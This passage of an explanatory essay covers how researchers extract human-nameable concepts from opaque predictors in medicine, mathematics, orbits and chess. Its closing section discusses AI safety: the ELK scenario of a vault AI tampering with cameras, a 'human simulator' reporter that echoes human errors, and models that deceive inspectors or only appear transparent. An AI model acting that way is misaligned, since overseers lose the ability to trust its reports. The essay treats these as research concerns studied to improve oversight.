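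| Rank of elliptic curves | 96.1% precision | Murmurations | Partial proof | – |

Some of these grades are debatable. The slur barely counts as confirmed, because its figures date from before the team opened its locked data. Grooming counts as confirmed rather than usable because individual raters agree poorly on it. For hip fractures, the share exceeds 100% because the hospital's records predicted fractures better than the image model did.

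### What the successes have in common

Extraction went furthest where the model had few inputs and each had a known meaning. When the calculation singled out λ and μ, the mathematicians had quantities they could combine, whereas a heat map of a retina shows only a location. The child protection notes helped in a similar way because investigators had already put the evidence into words.

Mathematical data are also exact. A knot's signature has no measurement error, while medical data can vary with the hospital that recorded them. New test cases are also easy to generate in mathematics. The knot team generated about 36,000 knots of a type they suspected might contain exceptions to their first conjecture. Researchers testing a sign of cancer survival need patients whose outcomes are known, and collecting those outcomes can take years.

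In several of these cases, a single factor also accounted for nearly all of the prediction. For knots that factor was the slope, and for aftershocks any one of the three stress quantities was enough. But grooming and heavy faces together left most of the mug shot network's predictions unexplained.

Unfortunately, people need a network least under these conditions. When there are a dozen meaningful inputs and one dominant factor, a simple formula often matches a network's performance, as it did for aftershocks. The result about graphs is the best exception, because its inputs were enormous and Davis accepts that ordinary statistics would not have worked. The colorectal cancer study is another exception because its network started from raw images, but that network was not very accurate.

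### Why the table can't give a success rate

More than half of the rows reach "confirmed" or better, but that is weak evidence of how often extraction works. A team that studies a network for a year and can't name anything has little to publish. The well-known cases usually involve a surprising prediction or an impressive discovery. Davis adds that everyone involved in the knot work had a "perverse incentive" to emphasise the role of AI, because that role made the work famous.

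Vague hypotheses also inflate the count of successes. "More prominent vessels" could mean longer, wider or more numerous ones, and a team that tries every version will probably find one that works. Dell and Rambachan cite a system that generated 3,296 candidate hypotheses, of which only 13 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, chance alone would produce about 165 apparent successes at the usual 5% threshold.

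Some explanation methods can also suggest false hypotheses. Rawal and colleagues altered a set of diabetes data so that age had no correlation with the disease, then trained a model on it. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, still rated age as somewhat important. The rival method that Rawal and colleagues were promoting passed the test. SHAP was the method in 39 of the 56 articles they counted, although "SHAP" was one of their search terms.

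To count fairly how often extraction succeeds, researchers would have to choose the models before anyone had tried to explain them, apply the same procedure to each, and publish every result. They could also include some data in which the outcome is unrelated to the input. Dell and Rambachan suggest measuring how often a procedure still produces a hypothesis that seems to hold up on such data.

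## Whether explaining the model explains the phenomenon

A named sign that predicts the outcome in new patients is useful however the network made its predictions. But researchers usually hope for more than another predictor. The team that found the slur in the ECG, for example, wants to know what is wrong with the hearts of people who die suddenly. To learn such things from a network, researchers reason that the model tracks the world and the explanation accurately describes the model, so the explanation also describes the world.

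*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that explaining a model does not necessarily explain the phenomenon it predicts, even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Researchers check reliability by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses any information about how the phenomenon produces those outcomes, so neither can show whether the model works the same way.

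### Two programs for a falling ball

For example, two programs can predict how far a dropped ball has fallen after a whole number of seconds, ignoring air resistance and rounding the acceleration to 10 metres per second every second. Program A tracks the ball's speed, which starts at zero. For each second, it adds the speed plus 5 to the distance, then raises the speed by 10. Program B squares the time and multiplies by 5, without using speed at all.

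| Seconds | Speed in program A | Distance, program A | Distance, program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

The programs agree for every number of seconds, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart. A faithful explanation of program A includes a steadily growing speed, while a faithful explanation of program B is that only the time since release matters, which is wrong as an account of falling. If somebody knocks the ball downwards after two seconds, adding 10 metres per second to its speed, it will have fallen 55 metres after three seconds, but program B's rule still gives 45.

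A researcher with program A would believe something true about falling balls. But a researcher with program B would have equally good evidence, namely a perfect record and a faithful explanation, so Oh and Jin conclude that the first researcher is merely lucky.

### Networks that learned orbits

Real networks can differ in much the same way. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits of a planet around a sun. Some networks could use the last 100 positions to predict the next one, and others only the last two. The team then tested how well a weighted sum of each network's internal activity could reproduce the gravitational force on the planet and the dimensions of its elliptical orbit.

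| Positions the network could use | Variation in force explained | Variation in the ellipse explained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |

The networks given 100 past positions seem to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Kepler might have. Those given two seem to calculate the sun's pull, as Newton would. The two groups made similar predictions, but the ellipse-fitting networks were more accurate because they handled noise better. A team that explained only the most accurate network would therefore have learned that orbits are ellipses, but not that the sun's pull produces them.

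A network that predicts accurately may not have learned a consistent law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and three left out the distance between the planet and the sun. The same search found Newton's law when the team ran it on another model that had been given the true masses, velocities and positions.

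This result may not apply to every network trained on orbits. Liu and colleagues blame part of the failure on how the earlier team divided positions into 7,000 steps, which gave the network no information about which positions were close together. The extra training may also have changed the network, so the five formulas may not describe how it originally predicted orbits.

### When more data doesn't help

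Oh and Jin also discuss networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the letter that marks left or right, among other things. To check that the networks used this letter, researchers swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's images. This changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The heat maps therefore accurately showed what the networks used, but they highlighted the letters in the same way as cloudy areas of lung. To tell which was the real sign of infection, the researchers needed to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

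In that case, the networks lost about half their performance when tested at new hospitals, which exposed the problem. But testing at new hospitals can't expose a confounder present at every hospital, as the posture of ill patients might be.

A single patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would show whether a network relied on posture or on disease. Researchers could create such a case by adding signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or they could look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either way, they need information about the disease or the ward that they can't get from the network.

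Researchers could build the right causes into the model from the start, and Oh and Jin accept that explaining such a model can describe the world. But the researchers would have supplied that part of the description themselves. For example, Liu and colleagues limited some networks to two positions because they already knew Newton's laws need no more. They also found the forces inside those networks only because they knew to look for them.

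### Candidate and confirmed explanations

Oh and Jin distinguish candidate explanations, which describe how a phenomenon could work, from confirmed explanations, which describe how it actually works. They think a faithful explanation of an accurate model can contribute to a candidate explanation but can never confirm it. Even a candidate has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists understand better, or at least be testable. Otherwise, it could just be a quirk of the training data.

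Confirming an explanation is harder than confirming that a feature is predictive. Delavari and colleagues confirmed five differences between men's and women's retinas, but any explanation of those differences, such as an effect of hormones on blood vessels, is still a hypothesis.

Oh and Jin's argument doesn't affect predictive claims, since doctors who only want to know who is at risk don't need the model to work the way the heart does.

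### More hopeful views

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, rather than the model's opacity, limits understanding. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world. One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but the model showed only that mild preferences about neighbours could segregate a city. Researchers later found some evidence that such preferences do affect where people live.

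Sullivan then compares three equally opaque networks. The first recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need attention. The second, Deep Patient, predicts many diseases from medical records. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes unexpectedly badly, probably because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that it partly predicts who gets tested. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, with AUCs of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women given five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

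Others think Sullivan underrates what opacity hides. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) point to AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Much good evidence connects it to real proteins, but its predictions don't reveal how proteins fold. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, similarly argues that the missing knowledge concerns the causes behind the associations a model has found. Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, regard link uncertainty as a kind of opacity, because it means not knowing which real-world regularity the model follows.

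Researchers can sometimes find out which quantities a network uses without understanding its inner workings. Boge and Mosig describe particle physics experiments in which adding known physical quantities to the training data hardly improved a network, while removing all information about them ruined its performance. The network must have been computing those quantities from the raw data, though the experiments didn't show how.

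Zednik and Boelsen see explanation methods mainly as tools for exploration, and they give an example of how such tools can mislead. If a bank's model gives an applicant a better credit score for a higher income, earning more will improve the score, because the model sets it. If a medical model predicts a lower risk of diabetes for a lighter patient, losing weight may or may not prevent the disease, but researchers can test whether it does. The same caution applies to StylEx and to morphed faces or heartbeats, because these methods change the model's input, not the patient or defendant.

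Some philosophers go further and say that opacity often doesn't matter for discovery. On this view, a network needs justifying only when people treat its output as a finding. If researchers use it only to decide where to look, they can justify the resulting claim in the usual way. The proof about knots, for instance, is valid regardless of where the idea came from.

*Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, that scientists learn from models that outperform them by combining explanation methods with tests of cause and effect. It describes turbulence research that used SHAP to identify the most important structures in a flow. A program that learned to control the flow did better when rewarded for weakening the structures responsible for drag than when rewarded for reducing drag directly. The paper warns that some explanations are illusory, and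 says relationships should be judged by whether they stay stable when somebody intervenes. *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2024) states that its proposed method assumes the model has learned causes, and that spurious patterns could lead scientists to the wrong answer.

### What is still in dispute

Much of this disagreement disappears if what is extracted from a model is treated as a hypothesis rather than a finding. Oh and Jin accept that a network can help supply candidate hypotheses, and the more optimistic writers accept that evidence from outside the model has to confirm them. The two sides still disagree on three points.

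One is how much credit a hypothesis deserves before anyone tests it. Oh and Jin show that accuracy and faithfulness can't prove a claim about causes, but evidence can fall short of proof and still count for something. In ordinary probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

For the two falling-ball programs, a perfect record is equally likely under either account, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record favours neither. But if the rival explanation is a scanner's grain, success on other scanners is much more likely when the sign is real, so that success raises the odds that it is. Ludwig and Mullainathan are therefore right that a network's hypothesis starts out more credible than a hunch as a claim about what predicts the outcome. How much more credible it starts out as a claim about causes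 depends on how often accurate networks happen to work like the thing they predict, which nobody has measured.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model can provide understanding without a mechanism, partly because they disagree about what "understanding" means. Boge and Mosig cite Räz and Beisbart, who think AlphaFold2 may help scientists understand proteins as a subject but not why proteins fold as they do.

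The last disagreement is about signals that can't be described briefly. The argument from discovery works only if the network leads to a claim that people can test without the network. If the best description of what a network uses is a list of several hundred weak cues, testing that list on new patients is just testing the network again. If a team names one sign that recovers a quarter of the network's performance, they learn nothing about the other three-quarters by confirming it.

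### Evidence from outside the model

New data can show that a sign predicts the outcome in cases other than those in which it was discovered. They can also distinguish between rival explanations, but only if they include cases where the explanations make different predictions. Ten patients chosen for that reason may be more informative than a thousand ordinary ones.

Researchers can test a proposed cause directly with independent measurements. If scarring produces the slur in the ECG, for example, tissue samples from people with the slur should show more scarring than samples from similar people without it. Eye scans could settle whether men have a thinner choroid than women, on which the evidence so far conflicts.

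Intervention is the strongest test of whether something is a cause, but it may not show how the cause works. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy, which killed many sailors. The naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment in the 18th century that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy gave sailors a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century because people didn't know what in the lemons cured scurvy, and they boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes.

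The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. Later work showed that the body needs it to make collagen, a protein that holds tissue together. A theory of this kind lets people work out in advance when a remedy or a predictive sign will stop working. Nobody yet has such a theory for most of the signs that researchers have extracted from networks.

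## What these cases show about translating the concepts of more capable AI

A retinal network makes one kind of prediction from one kind of image. More capable AI systems write software, make plans and do research, and people may need to know what such a system has learned before they act on its advice. If the system models the world in concepts that people lack, someone has to translate what it has learned into human terms, as researchers have tried to do for the network that predicts sudden death. People who work on AI safety disagree about how hard this will be.

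### Reporting what a model knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. But some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

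The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds the internal quantities that correspond to a human idea, such as "the diamond is in the room", and reports them. A human simulator predicts what a person who saw the footage would believe, and reports that. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when a correct answer matters most. If people mislabel any training cases, the human simulator does better in training, because it reproduces their mistakes.

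The same thing could happen with electrocardiograms. Suppose researchers trained the Mayo network, which detects atrial fibrillation in normal-looking traces, to describe each trace in words, using cardiologists' readings as the correct answers. The cardiologists would call these traces normal, and so would a human simulator, even when the network's own activity indicated that the patient probably had the condition. Researchers could fix this because other recordings show who has atrial fibrillation, but they have no such check when somebody has tampered undetectably with a camera.

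Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and describe a situation in which each could fail. One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But a direct translator also becomes more complicated the more the predictor's concepts differ from human ones. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, even counting the people in a room takes a long calculation, and at some point the human simulator becomes simpler than the direct translator.

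Another remedy is to have AI systems speed up science until people have concepts that match the AI's. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. A future version of AlphaFold might take far fewer resources to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds the way it does. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case, so they are describing possible failures, not predicting them.

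"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has a narrower goal than extracting a predictor's concepts. It seeks clear answers to ordinary questions about things like diamonds, which people could get without learning any of those concepts. A cardiologist would also benefit from a network that reliably reported scarring, even if nobody knew which details of the ECG trace revealed it.

### Whether AI systems will share human concepts

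Translation would be much easier if AI systems arrived at the same concepts as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth (2021) sets out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that they largely will. For most systems, only a small amount of the information in a full description matters far away. A tank of gas contains more molecules than anyone could list, but only a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, matter much outside the tank. Wentworth thinks human concepts are typically summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of learning system would settle on roughly the same ones.

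Wentworth adds, in slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. *Natural Abstractions* reviews the research programme and formalises several of its proofs, but criticises its progress so far and its relevance to AI safety.

Chess provides some support. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues could still accurately calculate many human chess concepts from the trained network's internal activity (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022).

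Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a less encouraging result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in an 18-layer network that plays at grandmaster level. Simple classifiers detected the concepts with about 80% to 85% accuracy from the activity of the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers drift towards alien representations. However, the low scores show that the known concepts are hard to detect in those layers, which doesn't establish that unknown concepts have replaced them. The network's only output is a choice of move, so the later layers may discard information that earlier ones have already used.

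Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once machines do things that people can't, and they reject the idea that it will close by itself as models grow. They accept that it may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance. They cite a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and say that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it.

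Unexplained predictors are weaker evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis than they may seem, because the hypothesis is about summaries that matter for many purposes. A person's sex is such a summary, but the slight differences it causes in the retina's blood vessels affect little else, so there is no reason to expect people to have a concept for them. The hypothesis would instead predict that the cause of a predictive feature has a short description, such as hormones in the retina or scarring in the heart.

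### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI studying the inner workings of networks, expected models to become easier to interpret and then harder. Hubinger (2019) describes this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, but warns that the account is his interpretation. Very simple models, such as weighted sums, are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions. Olah had found that more powerful image networks had clearer concepts, and expected this to continue up to about human level. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien. Hubinger suspects that this last decline in interpretability would shrink or disappear if AI systems helped people interpret the models.

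A retinal network could belong on either side of the peak. It far outperforms ophthalmologists at identifying a patient's sex, so its features might be crisp but alien. But it has learned nothing else about bodies, so they might be muddled instead. To find out, researchers could train a series of increasingly accurate networks on the same photographs and apply the same extraction method to each. If Olah is right, the share the method recovers should rise and then fall. The existing retinal figures don't test this, because they compare a single human score with two unrelated networks.

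Olah also hoped that people might use AI as a microscope. They would train a model to predict rather than act, look inside it, and use what they learned to make their own decisions. The teams that studied sudden death and colorectal cancer did much the same. Olah thought such models were unlikely to compete with systems that act. People have also explained only a small part of some predictors, so someone who uses only that part may lose most of the model's accuracy.

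### What the partial recoveries suggest

Pessimists can argue that the retina should have been an easy case. Ophthalmologists examine retinas every day, yet nobody can fully explain how Google's network tells men's from women's. A system that models economies, viruses and people will have far more features, and many of them won't correspond to anything a person can look at. Human vocabulary will therefore probably be even less adequate for describing such a system's features than it is for the retinal network's.

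Optimists can reply that scientists often lacked names for these features only because nobody had looked for them. Doctors quickly learned to use the retinal signs and to recognise tumour among fat. The named signs, such as longer vessels or a less steep line, combined familiar ideas and required no new kind of concept.

Neither argument fits the evidence very well. Researchers have named enough signs to show that people can describe part of what these networks use, but they have yet to explain the rest of the performance. It could come from signs that people will eventually name, from confounders, or from many weak cues. Pessimists are right only if much of it has no short description, and researchers have not yet tried hard enough to find out.

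Partial recovery is also less useful for checking an AI system than for science. Cardiologists can learn something from the slur in the ECG even though it accounts for only part of the network's performance. But someone checking the vault's predictor needs to find the one plan that involves tampering, and a description could fit nearly all of the predictions and still miss that plan.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

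The closest thing to a direct test comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching ahead with the help of its network. For each position, the search finds one line of play that it rates best and others that it rates worse. At every step of a line, the activity in one layer of the network is a list of numbers, z. The team looked for another list, v, such that

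v · z (best line) ≥ v · z (worse line)

at every step. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. The list v then represents a candidate concept, something that the chosen plan contains more of than the rejected ones. A reversed version of the condition finds things that the chosen plan avoids.

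The method produces many candidate concepts that are useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them. For each one, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept could be rebuilt more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

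Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
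| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 25% | 47% |

They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of four per concept. The article reports a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply at least 0.3, so a 95% confidence interval would span at least about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

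It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. When the team taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept's positions with random positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison with the grandmasters, so the experiment can't show whether they learned a concept or only learned to look for strange moves.

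In one puzzle that illustrates such a concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, which would normally be a bad trade. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

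Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, and admit that this may not capture it fully. Chess players would understand every word of that description, but it would not be enough for them to find the move. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples, like the volunteers who learned to detect abnormal mammograms without being told what to look for. People may be able to learn some machine concepts this way without having names for them. But the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so we can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire this way.

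### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for concepts like these. A new word is short enough to use in a sentence, and people can combine it with other words. It also discourages them from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as the nearest human one. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment.

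Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They chose a concept, such as one-sentence answers, and had a stronger model write examples. They added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary, put it into requests of the form "Give me a ___ answer", and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word until Gemma produced answers like the examples.

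The team also asked Gemma what each new word meant, although nobody had trained it on a definition. They checked each reply by putting it into the request in place of the new word and measuring how Gemma's answers changed. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% matches the examples.

| Concept | New word | Gemma's description of it | Gemma's best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
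| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked well on average, but a description that works on a model can still mislead a person. When the team asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma's list included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 to 4. English speakers wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief", so the team's check shows how a model interprets a description, but people may interpret it differently.

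The seven concepts in the table were also human ones that the team had picked in advance. The earlier paper came closer to a machine concept. The team had an older Gemma model score its own answers out of five, then trained a new word on the difference between the answers it scored highest and lowest. Answers to requests for extremely good answers, in the new word's sense, averaged 3.8, against 3.2 for requests for the opposite. The opposite request also produced a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe, and the answers the model scored lowest were often refusals. So the word revealed something about the model's standards, but the difference in average scores was small.

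### Proofs that people can check

In 2026, AI systems settled several long-standing open problems in mathematics, and people could check the results and restate them in standard terms. Based on Olah's curve, one might expect that nobody could follow the arguments, because the systems outperformed mathematicians on these problems.

Referees and proof-checking programs reject any step in a proof that doesn't follow from accepted definitions, so a system that relied on a concept humans lack would have to translate it into standard terms before anyone accepted the result. The proof need not reveal how the system found it. A counterexample can reveal even less, because people can confirm that it works without learning why anyone would think to try it.

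The results are still good evidence for one of the optimists' claims, that a system that can write can translate much of what it has worked out, at least when a strict check rejects every failed translation. Medicine has no such check. A cardiologist can't derive a patient's risk of death from a slurred line through a series of accepted steps, and has to wait for data.

### How far the comparison holds

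Researchers can check whether a medical predictor is right, but they often won't be able to do this with more capable systems. An ultrasound scan shows whether a heart is weak, so people can test a proposed sign of weakness without trusting the network. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with cases where nobody has the correct answer.

A retinal network also has no goals, and its predictions don't depend on what people think of its explanations. If people reward a system for plans and explanations they approve of, it may learn to produce convincing explanations whether or not they are true. According to Hubinger, Olah's hope of catching problems by inspecting a model assumes that the model isn't actively trying to deceive the people inspecting it. Rewarding a model for transparency could also teach it only to look transparent. The human simulator is a problem even if the model has no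 motive to deceive, because ordinary training on human judgments can produce it.

These predictors may be harder to translate because they are narrow. A network that only has to tell men's eyes from women's gains nothing by separating the effect of hormones from a quirk of the camera, as long as both predict the label. A system that uses the same concept for many tasks would do better to represent the effect of hormones, because the camera quirk would not help with other tasks. If Wentworth is right, broad systems should have more concepts that people can recognise, but they will also have many more concepts to translate. Christiano and colleagues think it is possible that large language models already do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation.

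Perhaps the biggest difference between these predictors and more capable AI is language. A system that can talk might suggest names for its own features, or for those of a retinal network, and answer questions about them. A language model has already named another model's features, in this case themes in child protection notes. But a system that learned to describe things from human writing may choose the description a person would have chosen, which is the human simulator's mistake. GPT-5's labels for the units of a protein model could contain the same mistake.

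When researchers have the correct answers, they can test a name for a feature by giving it to people who have never seen the model's output and asking them to sort new cases. The Italian pathologists did something similar when they looked for tumour among fat without knowing which patients had died. The name "lack" would fail this test, even though it shortened the answers of two language models.
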